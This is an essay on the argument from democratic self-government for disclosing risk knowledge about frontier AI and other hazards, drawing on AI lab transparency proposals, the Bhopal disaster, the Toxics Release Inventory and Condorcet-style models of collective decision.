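# Democratic self-government as a reason to disclose the risks of frontier AI and other technologies

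## What is the argument from self-government, and how does it differ from individual consent?

According to the argument from self-government, the makers of a dangerous technology should disclose what they know of its dangers because a people cannot legitimately decide what to do about the technology while only the firms or officials who build it have that knowledge. The argument would apply to reactors or pesticides as well as to software. It now matters a good deal for artificial intelligence, where a few companies, known as frontier AI developers, build the most capable general-purpose models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

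*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of these models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. "Catastrophic risk" usually refers to the most extreme cases of the first two, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

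Outsiders mostly depend on the companies for this sort of information. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that frontier developers have the most complete picture of their models' capabilities and risks. They cited a 2024 index of how much 14 developers make public, in which the average score was 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the models' effects once in use. Some of this is changing. After OpenAI published a record of how its models' raw ability to predict text has improved, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. "Risk knowledge" here means what a developer or official knows or believes about how a technology could cause harm, how likely that is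 and how good the safeguards are.

### The five premises

The argument runs as follows (strictly, the last line is its conclusion).

1. Whether and how a society accepts a risk that falls on all of it is a matter for collective decision.
2. Such a decision is legitimate only if the people who make it can know what is at stake.
3. Developers hold risk knowledge that others cannot obtain.
4. Withholding that knowledge therefore lets developers settle a public question.
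5. So developers owe disclosure.

An invented case illustrates the democratic ground for disclosure. A legislature of 100 members is about to vote on a bill that would require developers to get a licence before releasing very capable models. One firm that would need the licence has an internal estimate that its next model has a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster with thousands of deaths. The firm has not lied or broken any law, but it has not published the estimate, and members on both sides have been debating as though the chance were far smaller. The bill fails by 52 votes to 48.

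Premise 1 is about who gets to trade a technology's risks against its benefits, and leaves open which trade is right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This objection would hold even if Altman were right about the benefits. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, go further and want a citizens' assembly, independent of labs and national governments, to consider how fast the technology should advance. The rival view is guardianship, the political scientist Robert Dahl's term for rule by a minority thought to be specially qualified. The main test of premise 1 is whether the history of nuclear secrecy supports rule by experts.

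Premise 2 is too strong if it means that voters must know everything relevant. Legislatures always act in partial ignorance. With AI, they can act early and risk entrenching measures that do not work, or wait for proof and leave society exposed, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Ignorance that nobody can remove does not seem to make a vote illegitimate. The premise is more plausible when it covers only ignorance that somebody could remove and chooses not to, as in the licensing case, where the firm had the estimate on file. It may also be better to treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a four-step scale for AI governance on which proprietary decision criteria or inaccessible justifications leave legitimacy "strained". The bottom grade, "failing", covers private actors who exercise something like governmental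 authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. On a scale like that, the firm's silence makes the vote on the licensing bill less legitimate but does not void it.

To test premise 2, we can ask what information a good collective decision depends on and whether the public can use technical knowledge at all. Timing also matters, because knowledge that arrives after a technology has spread may come too late for anyone to control it. Another question is philosophical and concerns publicity, the requirement that the principles by which power is used can be openly known and defended. Immanuel Kant and John Rawls each gave a version of this requirement, and we can ask what each version would require of a company's internal risk policies.

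The evidence for premise 3 is fairly good, though less clear-cut than the 2% in the example. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's main finding, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take the basis for METR's conclusions largely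 on trust.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two, while the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The numerical gap is small, but the public version left out how close the estimate was to two, which a legislator would want to know.

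However, developers may not know very much about the risks themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. So a good deal of risk knowledge consists of raw observations and informed worry, which is a reason to define the term to include beliefs. Summarising an Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most capable internal models can be safely released. These employees could be mistaken, but their belief would still bear on a vote, and the public learned of it from a news story.

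Premise 3 would be weaker if legislatures could learn about a technology on their own, so one way to test it is to examine which institutions help them do so. Another is to examine what the public needs to know from developers to deliberate about frontier AI, since some of what companies keep private may not matter to any public decision.

Premise 4 probably needs a weaker reading of "settle". If publication had changed the votes of three of the 52 opponents, the bill would have passed, and it would be fair to say that the firm's silence settled the matter. But if all 52 objected to the cost of licensing and would have voted the same way regardless, the silence changed nothing. On the weaker reading, the firm controls whether legislators hear of a consideration that could have changed their votes, which is a kind of power over the decision even when it doesn't affect the result. We can test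 how large this power is in practice by looking at how lobbying with private knowledge of risks distorts decisions. Manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort to make established findings look unsettled, raises the further question of whether the wrong is withholding information or something more active.

A reader could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Perhaps the state has a duty to demand the information, but the firm has no duty to volunteer it, so it matters whether transparency duties bind private companies as well as governments. It also matters whether the duty still applies when no individual could act on the information. If it doesn't, the democratic argument adds little to the older case for telling people about hazards. The duty can hardly be absolute, since a firm may have decent reasons to withhold a trade secret or a detail that would help an attacker.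 Premise 5 is best read as a duty to disclose unless such reasons outweigh it.

### Two grounds for telling people about a danger

That older argument underlies informed consent in medicine and warning labels on products. A doctor explains the risks of an operation so that the patient can decide whether to have it. The argument appeals to autonomy, holding that people should know about risks because each of them needs that knowledge to run their own life. A single act of concealment can violate both autonomy and self-government. Bommasani and colleagues observe that when tobacco companies suppressed research, they limited consumers' choices and also undermined state policy. But the two grounds for disclosure don't always apply together, as the licensing case shows.

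The two grounds differ first in who holds the claim. If the autonomy ground applies, everyone who faces the hazard has their own claim, including people in other countries who have no vote on the bill. On the democratic ground, the claim belongs to the electorate as a whole. A citizen or a legislator can press it, but only on everyone's behalf, and someone who has never used an AI model has the same share in it as the firm's best customer. People in other countries have no share in it, and some will count that against the democratic ground, since the disaster would harm them too.

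The two arguments also differ in what the information is for. A resident who learned of the 2% estimate could cancel a subscription, but that would not make the resident any safer. Bommasani and colleagues make this point by contrasting AI with seat belts and tobacco, where people can greatly reduce their own risk through their own behavior. Individuals, they write, cannot meaningfully "opt out" of the society-wide effects of AI once it is in wide use. They similarly contrast tobacco, which mostly harms its users, with fossil fuels, where the companies' private research was relevant to whole populations. A legislature, by contrast, could clearly use the estimate. It would also want information that a consumer would not, such as how the firm arrived at the figure and how much of the risk a licensing scheme would remove.

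A patient who doesn't want to hear the risks can usually release the doctor from explaining them, but no single citizen can release the firm from disclosing its risks. If one legislator prefers not to see the estimate, the other 99 still need it. Nor do a million users waive the electorate's claim to the information by accepting the terms of service. The electorate as a whole could presumably waive that claim through a statute that keeps some class of information secret, as states do with weapons designs. But premise 2 would apply to that vote too, and legislators would need at least a rough idea of what they were agreeing not to see.

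The last difference is in what the firm must do to meet the duty. The autonomy ground requires it to reach each person at risk with something that person can understand. The firm could meet the democratic ground by putting the estimate and its reasoning on the public record a month before the vote, where members, journalists and rival experts could attack it, even if most residents never heard about it. A clear notice sent to every household the day after the vote might satisfy the autonomy ground, but it would come too late to inform the vote. A confidential briefing for the committee in charge of the bill is a harder case, because it informs some of the people who vote, but the citizens who judge them at the next election cannot see what they acted on. Tiered access, which gives the public, legislators, regulators and auditors different amounts of detail, may be the best arrangement available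 where full publication would be dangerous, but it is less clear whether it fully meets the duty.

### The argument in AI politics

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of the argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and were looking for what they could agree on. Every frontier company, they noted, had said that AI policy should be set democratically. Such deliberation is "simply impossible", they wrote, if the public and even many experts have no idea what the companies are building. They expected errors in both directions, with a misinformed public passing "clueless laws" or else failing to act when it should. And they warned that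 systems of great power might one day be known only inside the companies and perhaps at the top of the American government, an imbalance they thought inconsistent with a republic. Their proposal had four parts, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

- A developer tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one. It discloses the fact and not the method, and a federal body could pass the news on without naming the company.
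- It publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes its safety cases, meaning its explanations of why its models will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Redactions are allowed, and no regulator has to approve the document.
- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection, modelled on the final text of SB 1047.

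The first measure allows anonymity, which suggests that it serves self-government more than individual choice. A public can learn much of what it needs to decide whether to regulate without knowing the company's name, but someone choosing between products would need it. The second measure rests on both grounds. Ball and Kokotajlo argued that published principles help users tell intended behaviour from unintended, and that people deserve to know them "as a matter of basic democratic rights".

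Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed much more disclosure. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes its plan for an agreement between the United States and China under which, roughly, everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see. That would include training code and model designs, the sort of proprietary detail that the 2024 proposal did not cover. It is hard to justify this much disclosure by the argument from self-government alone. The plan relies on a different reason, which is that two rival states need to monitor each other and agree on what to ban.

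The California report, which Newsom requested in the same month as the veto, makes a more practical case for transparency. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a government which understands developers' practices will buy AI more carefully, design better policy and target its limited enforcement better. They often favour disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to spot technological harms first, though they accept that an agency or a credible auditor is sometimes the right audience. They call transparency an instrumental goal and say it needs independent verification to be effective. Their case supports premise 2 only in part, because most of their argument for public disclosure would fail if officials could make equally good policy in private. The democratic argument would still hold, because it rests on the public's claim to take part in the decision and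 not just to benefit from it.

The developers themselves accept much of the argument. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and test results, partly to give policymakers evidence for deciding whether more regulation is warranted. By September 2026 the company was writing more bluntly, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and that the public needs more information as it considers whether to slow the technology down. It also published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its computing power goes.

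OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes close to stating the first three premises. The company wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one lab, that "effective governance requires visibility", and that policymakers have only a limited view of progress towards AI that improves itself. The remedy it proposes is narrower than these premises might suggest. Developers would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets. But outside assessors' findings on self-improvement would go to a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would inform policymakers. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a release.

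These statements do not show that the argument is sound, but they make it awkward for either company to dispute premises 1 to 3. A sceptic might add that disclosure is easy for developers to support because it burdens them less than licensing would, and Anthropic did stress in 2025 that any rules should stay "lightweight". That suspicion has fitted Anthropic less well since June 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation, with technical testing modelled on aviation. The argument from self-government would still apply under binding regulation, because legislators need the same knowledge to write the rules.

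## Does the duty hold when no individual could act on the information?

Individuals can do nothing to avoid some hazards. Someone who lives near a dirty factory can in principle move, but nobody can move away from a pandemic that an AI model helped someone start, or from whatever disaster the 2% estimate in the licensing case refers to. If people should be told about dangers because they can then avoid them, that reason seems not to apply to these hazards.

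The autonomy argument for disclosure does weaken in this case, and it then rests mostly on people's ability to plan their lives. Someone who expects a disaster within ten years might stop saving for retirement, put off having children or make up with an estranged brother. Someone who would change none of these plans may still want to make peace with the danger.

These are decent reasons to tell people, but people need the information for planning only if the risk to each of them is large. Suppose the disaster in the licensing case would kill 5,000 people in a country of ten million. Each resident's chance of dying in it is then 0.02 × 5,000 / 10,000,000, or one in 100,000, which shouldn't change anybody's plans. The legislature, on the same estimate, faces a one-in-50 chance of losing thousands of citizens.

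### From Bhopal to the Toxics Release Inventory

American right-to-know law owes a good deal to a disaster whose victims had few ways to avoid it. Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and spread over some of the poorest parts of the city. In *Bhopal's Trials of Knowledge and Ignorance*, the science and law scholar Sheila Jasanoff (2007) recounts that it hit especially hard in a colony across the street from the plant, where most residents were Muslims or low-caste Hindus. The exact death toll is unknown. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution* gives more than 2,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries, while *The Public Right to Know*, a defence of disclosure laws by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, gives more than 3,000 deaths.

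A right to know might not have saved the people living near the Bhopal plant. In *The Bhopal disaster and the right to know*, Jasanoff (1988) wanted more people to have a right to risk information and more organizations to have a duty to supply it, including estimates of probability where none yet existed. But she concluded that knowledge is meaningful only when people also have the power to take preventive action, so those with a right to know also needed a part in the decision to import the technology. A family across the street from the plant could hardly have exercised that power alone.

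Shortly after Bhopal, a chemical release at a pesticide plant in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act is best known for creating the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of chemical releases run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the original rules, a manufacturing plant with ten or more full-time employees had to report each year how much of each listed chemical it released. This applied if the plant made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Plants estimated their own figures, and the Inventory did not limit how much they could release.

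Jasanoff's account of this right is plainly about politics rather than private choice. The EPA also described the Inventory's goal in political terms, in a statement Jasanoff quotes about empowering citizens to "hold companies and local governments accountable" for their management of toxic chemicals. Susan Hadden, who wrote an early book on the subject, claimed in 1989 that community right to know was a powerful approach to risk communication as well as a legal matter, according to *Risk communication and community right to know*. Her description fits either purpose, since a warning label, which informs private choice, also communicates risk.

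### What the Inventory changed

If the right had mainly served private choice, households would probably have used the data to decide where to live. The evidence is mixed. Earlier research found that the Inventory did not influence households' behavior, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that additional Inventory data led them to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

Investors reacted more clearly. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return otherwise expected. On the day the first Inventory figures came out in 1989, the companies in it lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value. One reason Hamilton gave for the losses was the prospect of stricter scrutiny from regulators, environmentalists and the plants' neighbours. Investors were therefore betting partly on what other people would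 do with the data, so their reaction doesn't simply favour the private reading, even though they were presumably looking after their own money.

In *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, Fung and O'Rourke (2000) examine what those people did. Between 1988 and 1995, reported releases and transfers of the roughly 330 chemicals on the list fell by 45%. Fung and O'Rourke attributed much of this to a kind of blacklisting. Journalists and campaigners used the data to rank plants, and the public pressured the worst. Those companies cleaned up, others cut emissions to stay off the next list, and the following year's data showed a new set of laggards. More than 800 newspaper and magazine articles blacklisted polluters in this way. In Boulder County, Colorado, the 1989 figures showed that Syntex Chemicals emitted the most toxic air pollution, and after a local campaign the company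 agreed to halve its emissions by 1994. Monsanto pledged a 90% cut just before the first figures appeared. In a survey of citizen groups that used the data, 85% said they had used it to pressure plants, and 58% said the plants they targeted eventually took steps to cut pollution at its source.

It is much less certain that disclosure caused the 45% fall. Fung and O'Rourke conceded that some of the reductions happened only on paper, for instance when plants reclassified on-site recycling as "in-process recovery". They also noted that up to a third of plants failed to report in a given year. The Inventory counted pounds without regard to toxicity, so a plant could improve its figures by switching to a smaller amount of a more toxic chemical.

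The reporting thresholds can also exaggerate the fall in releases. If a plant that uses 11,000 pounds of a solvent a year and releases 4,000 trims its use to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report. The 4,000 pounds then disappear from the Inventory, even though the plant may still release 3,600. Lori Snyder estimated this effect in a paper for EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), using data from Massachusetts, where plants must also report how much of each chemical they use. In the worst case, the thresholds accounted for 40% of the apparent fall in the state's releases. If the same were true nationally, which she did not show, the 45% fall would shrink to 27%.

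Ordinary regulation may also explain part of the fall. Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan, in the same EPA proceedings, cite a survey from the early 1990s in which the two reasons plants gave most often for cutting releases were compliance with regulations and the health of their employees. However, the data prompted some of that regulation. In 1989 Louisiana ranked third among the states for toxic emissions in the Inventory, and the legislature, partly in response, passed a law intended to halve them by 1994. By 1995 Louisiana led the country in reductions, according to Fung and O'Rourke.

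Disclosure probably produced some real reductions, though fewer than its admirers say. No study separates the causes cleanly, so the effect can't be given as a number. Louisiana is the most useful case for the argument from self-government, because a resident acting alone could have done little about the state's air, while the legislature did a good deal.

### One vote among a million

The Inventory's record does not refute an objection that the economist Anthony Downs made famous in 1957. Downs argued that it is often rational for citizens to stay ignorant about politics. Learning about an issue takes time, and a voter gains at most *p* × *B* from it, where *p* is the chance that her vote decides the result and *B* is how much better off she would be if the better side won.

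Suppose the licensing bill goes to a referendum with a million other voters, and the share in favour is equally likely to land anywhere between 45% and 55%. The chance that the others tie and her vote decides the result is about one in 100,000. Even if the right result is worth $10,000 to her, the information is worth at most ten cents, which is less than a minute of her reading time is worth. So she can do no more with the firm's estimate by voting than by cancelling her subscription. On this view, the democratic ground fails in the same cases as the autonomy ground.

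But the objection would also apply to the legislature. The bill would still have failed, 51 to 49, if only one of its 52 opponents had switched sides. It would be very odd to conclude that none of the 52 had any claim to see the estimate. The legislature makes the decision, and the estimate is useful to it. The same is true of an electorate. Downs's explanation of why voters don't inform themselves does not imply that the electorate has no use for information.

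This reply shows who has the claim, but it leaves a practical problem. Publishing a risk report achieves nothing if nobody reads it. An electorate can read a report only if some of its members do, and reading it is worth only ten cents to each of them.

Downs himself expected citizens to leave much of the work to parties, interest groups and the press, and experience with the Inventory suggests that they do. Hardly anyone in Boulder County needed to study the database for the campaign against Syntex to succeed. Soon after the first figures came out, Lynn (1990) wrote in *Public Participation in Risk Management Decisions* that the new laws provided only data, and that one way for the public to turn data into a basis for action was to work with intermediaries who could interpret it. Disclosure makes this work easier, and a group with 50,000 members can justify hours of reading that no single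 member could.

Some statistical evidence supports this. Kraft, Abel and Stephan examined 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997 and compared states by the ratio of plants that cut their releases to plants that increased them. Membership of conservation groups per thousand residents was the best predictor of this ratio, even after they controlled for how liberal each state's policies were. This is a correlation across 40 states, and whatever leads people to join the Sierra Club may also lead managers to pollute less. Campa (2018), in *Press and leaks*, found that plants with more newspapers based nearby had lower toxic emissions. But that result held only in industries that make consumer goods, which suggests that the press worked partly through customers. The result therefore also gives some support to the private reading, although a boycott, like a vote, works only if many people take part.

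Relying on intermediaries has drawbacks. Places with few newspapers or campaign groups presumably get less from the same data. Blacklisting depends on figures that anyone can compare across thousands of plants, and nobody can yet rank AI developers by their estimates of catastrophic risk in the same way. Building the necessary expertise can also take decades. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Mary Graham describes how American securities law began with modest reporting rules in 1933 and gradually gave accountants, auditors and rating agencies a stake in better disclosure. She expects AI transparency to take a similarly long effort, and warns that busy consumers may have no real choice of safer products in the meantime.

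Even if intermediaries do most of the reading, the firm should give its estimate to the public as well, and the best reason is citizens' equal standing. A citizen's vote is almost never decisive, but few people would accept that as a reason to take it away, because the vote marks her as one of the people entitled to decide. If only a few approved readers can see the facts behind that decision, she has a lower status than they do, even if she would never have looked. She also can't check whether those readers are serving her or themselves.

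Equal standing, however, does not settle how much detail the public record should contain. A summary open to everyone respects equal standing but may lack the detail a campaign group or legislator needs. The case for disclosing enough to be useful depends on the collective decision and on the people who will read the material.

### When the polity cannot act either

In the cases so far, someone could act on the information, even if no individual could do so alone. Now suppose that astronomers find a giant asteroid on course for Earth, and that nobody can deflect it or get out of its way. The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'* reported that Geoffrey Sommer, of the RAND Corporation, thought the authorities should not tell the public in such a case, because "ignorance for the populace is bliss". He expected a warning to do only harm, by causing public panic and pointless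 activity among policymakers.

Sommer's worry about the harm warnings can do is reasonable. His later study of the asteroid threat, Sommer (2004), emphasizes the social harm of false alarms and argues that people who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them. These concerns are a good reason to check a warning before publishing it and to publish its uncertainty, but a weak reason to hide a danger that the checks have confirmed.

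His proposal relies on someone correctly deciding that nothing can be done, and secrecy prevents anyone else from finding a mistake in that decision. Lynn retells a story, reportedly true, about a lorry that jammed in the entrance to a tunnel because it was a centimetre too tall. The police, the fire department and the tunnel experts could think of nothing short of dismantling the lorry or the tunnel, until a small boy suggested letting some air out of the tyres. An asteroid is a harder problem, but the people keeping it secret would also be the only people looking for a solution. A society that cannot prevent a disaster still has things to decide, such as whether to keep the schools open or how to share out what it has saved.

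Even if the experts are right that no useful decision is left, any survivors can still hold others to account. After Bhopal, Union Carbide denied knowing medical facts about the toxicity of the gas, which Jasanoff says left victims without any known antidote or treatment. In 1989 the Indian government accepted a settlement of $470 million, which closed the legal claims against the company and ended the official inquiry into what had happened. Abdul Jabbar, whose family had lived two kilometres from the plant, told Jasanoff in 2004 that he wanted to see Union Carbide's former chairman jailed, if only for one day. Whether jailing him would have been just depends on who knew what, and when.

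This kind of accountability requires less than the licensing case did. It requires a firm to keep its risk estimates and open them to an inquiry afterwards, but not to publish them beforehand. It may still do some good in advance, since a manager who expects investigators to read an internal estimate has a reason to take it seriously.

If the asteroid were going to kill everyone, no inquiry would follow. Voters could still remove the officials who had neglected the search for asteroids, but they would gain little by it. Most people who wanted the warning would want it so that they could settle their affairs and be with their families. Autonomy is therefore a better reason to tell them than democratic self-government, even though it was too weak to support disclosing a one-in-100,000 risk.

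## What information does a good collective decision depend on?

A legislature that has seen the firm's 2% estimate should make a better decision about the licensing bill than one that hasn't. Theories of epistemic democracy, according to which democracy is valuable partly because it tends to reach good decisions, address how much better. Some of these theories are mathematical, so we can use them to roughly compare the effect of adding voters with the effect of adding evidence. However, Premise 2 is about legitimacy, and a bad decision can still be legitimate.

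### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the best-known result in 1785. Suppose that *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that *n* is odd, so there are no ties. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct answer. The votes are also independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is correct is then

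*M* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one of them. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the electorate grows.

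By the same arithmetic, a majority is right less often than its individual members when each is right less than half the time. If each of the 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks this could easily happen because people have systematic views. In a society full of racists or sexists, for example, votes on race or sex could well be less accurate than a coin toss. A legislature whose members all underestimate the same danger could have the same problem.

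Independence is also hard to achieve. Even when a secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, they may still read the same newspaper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several causes that votes can have in common, including evidence, concepts and distractions. Because of these shared causes, learning that one voter is wrong should make us expect more errors from the rest.

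### When everyone has the same evidence

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) worked out what happens when voters share all their evidence. They imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the hair, so enlarging the jury adds people who are likely to draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

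Their model has two stages. The evidence points the right way with probability *q*, meaning that an ideal reader of it would vote correctly. Each voter then reads the evidence as the ideal reader would with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority can be correct in two ways: the evidence is good and most voters read it well, or the evidence is misleading and most voters misread it. So if *M* is Condorcet's formula, the probability of a correct majority is

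*q* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *M*)

Suppose that the public evidence about a technology supports the right choice 70% of the time, and that each voter independently reads it correctly 60% of the time. A single voter is then right 54% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is right about 69% of the time. Adding more voters can't raise this above 70%, because a majority that reads misleading evidence correctly still makes the wrong choice.

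Now suppose the firm has test results that would raise *q* to 90% if added to the public evidence. The table shows the effect of publishing them, including in cases where the new material is harder to read.

| Evidence | One voter | 101 voters | Limit for a huge electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, each voter right 60% of the time | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| Public evidence only (*q* = 70%, *p* = 60%) | 54% | 69% | 70% |
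| Firm's results added (*q* = 90%, *p* = 60%) | 58% | 88% | 90% |
| Firm's results added, harder to read (*p* = 55%) | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| Firm's results added, mostly misread (*p* = 45%) | 46% | 22% | 10% |

Once a group is as large as a legislature, the better evidence helps far more than extra voters. If the firm keeps its results private, going from 101 voters to a hundred million gains about one percentage point. Publishing the results to the original 101 voters gains 19 points.

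The figures are also relevant to guardianship. If eleven members of the firm's staff had the private results and each read them correctly 60% of the time, together they would be right just over 70% of the time. They would beat an electorate of any size that had only the public evidence. This is a weak reason to let them decide, because in this example they read evidence no better than anyone else. Their whole advantage comes from access, and they would lose it if the firm published the results. Even a lone expert who read the full evidence correctly 80% of the time would be right only 74% of the time, compared with 88% for the 101 ordinary readers.

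A landslide vote doesn't help either. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the licensing scheme is as likely to be needed as not. If ten million people with only the public evidence then vote unanimously that it isn't needed, the outsider should still be no more than 70% confident that they are right. Dietrich and List draw the equivalent conclusion about trials, that even a unanimous jury of ten million can't remove reasonable doubt if the evidence isn't reliable enough to do so.

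Voters could avoid the limit if each produced new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient for a virus. But something about the patient's physiology could make all the tests unreliable, so even the doctors' votes may share a cause. Members of the public who try out a released AI model are in a similar position to the doctors, but they can't test a model that the developer uses only internally.

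The last row of the table is the most serious warning for advocates of disclosure. If the firm's results are so technical that voters tend to draw the wrong conclusion from them, publishing them makes the vote much worse. Whether the public can use technical knowledge is an empirical question, but the table suggests that disclosure can help even when the material is hard. Voters in the fourth row read the fuller evidence less accurately than the public evidence, yet 101 of them still decide better with it.

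### What the model leaves out

This assumes that the question has a correct answer. The question of whether the firm's next model could help cause a disaster clearly has one. But whether the model's benefits justify a 2% chance of disaster is partly a matter of values, and some philosophers doubt that such questions have correct answers. The 70% limit may therefore apply only to the factual part of the vote. The estimate is no less useful, because even people who think the trade-off is purely a matter of preference need to know how likely a disaster is to weigh that risk against the benefits.

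The model also assumes that people vote for what they believe is correct. Even voters who all want the right result may have a reason to vote against their own belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a member of a nine-person jury believes that the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly, in which case four competent people must think he is innocent, so perhaps she should vote to acquit. If everyone reasoned like this, the jury would acquit a defendant whom all nine believed guilty. Legislators have more ordinary reasons to vote insincerely, such as party discipline and donors, and better evidence does little to change the votes of those who would ignore it.

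Finally, *q* is fixed in the model, and evidence misleads only through bad luck, as the hair did. But a firm with a stake in the vote can choose which results to release, so the public evidence may be less reliable than it would be by luck alone.

### What citizens have to know

Voters in Condorcet's model need to know only enough to be right more often than not on the question before them. They don't have to understand why they are right or talk to one another. In *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), Elizabeth Anderson thought this model left out much of what makes democracy intelligent. She compared three models by how well they account for the variety of people who take part, how discussion and voting work together, and feedback such as elections and protests.

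One of the three is the "diversity trumps ability" theorem of the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. Under certain conditions, a team chosen at random from a large, varied pool of problem-solvers beats a team of the best individual solvers, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. For this theorem to apply, citizens need different ways of tackling a problem rather than the same facts. But it also assumes that everyone can tell when a proposed solution is better than the last one. Legislators might think of a hundred amendments to the licensing bill, but without the firm's data they would struggle to say which would reduce the risk most.

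Anderson preferred the model of the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as a kind of experiment. A society tries out a policy, the people who live with it report what went wrong, and the society revises it. Much of the relevant knowledge belongs to ordinary people. In one of Anderson's examples, community forestry groups in South Asia that were run by men made poor rules because they excluded the women who gathered firewood and fodder and knew the forest well. On Dewey's model, citizens need to know the results of the policies they have tried and have a way to tell others about them.

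Learning from failed experiments works badly for a disaster that must not happen even once. The closest substitutes for a failed experiment are near misses, test results and forecasts, and with frontier AI the developer often holds these. Dewey's model therefore gives a good reason to disclose incidents that happen inside the company, a reason that an argument focused on the 2% estimate would leave out.

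*The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, a computer simulation study, similarly finds that when subgroups of jurors have different information, representing them equally can help the jury reach the right verdict. If one subgroup has particularly strong evidence, the jury may need that subgroup to take part. For the licensing bill, the firm's staff have the strongest evidence, and they can contribute it by testifying, without getting extra votes.

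Estlund and the political theorist Hélène Landemore both value democracy for the decisions it produces. According to *Does This Democracy Work*, Estlund requires democracy to do better than a fair coin toss, while Landemore requires it to do better than rule by experts. Estlund doesn't list facts that citizens must know. He accepts that a system made up mostly of selfish, uninformed voters would fail his test, but he is wary of concluding much from voters' poor quiz results. He notes that parents also do badly on quizzes about raising children and may still make good decisions about their own.

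Landemore, in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, argues that majority rule is valuable at least partly because it tends to produce smart decisions. Her book *Democratic Reason* draws on Condorcet and also on the diversity prediction theorem, as the review *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014) explains. That theorem is an identity about averages:

(error of the group's average guess)² = average of the individual (errors)² − variance of the guesses

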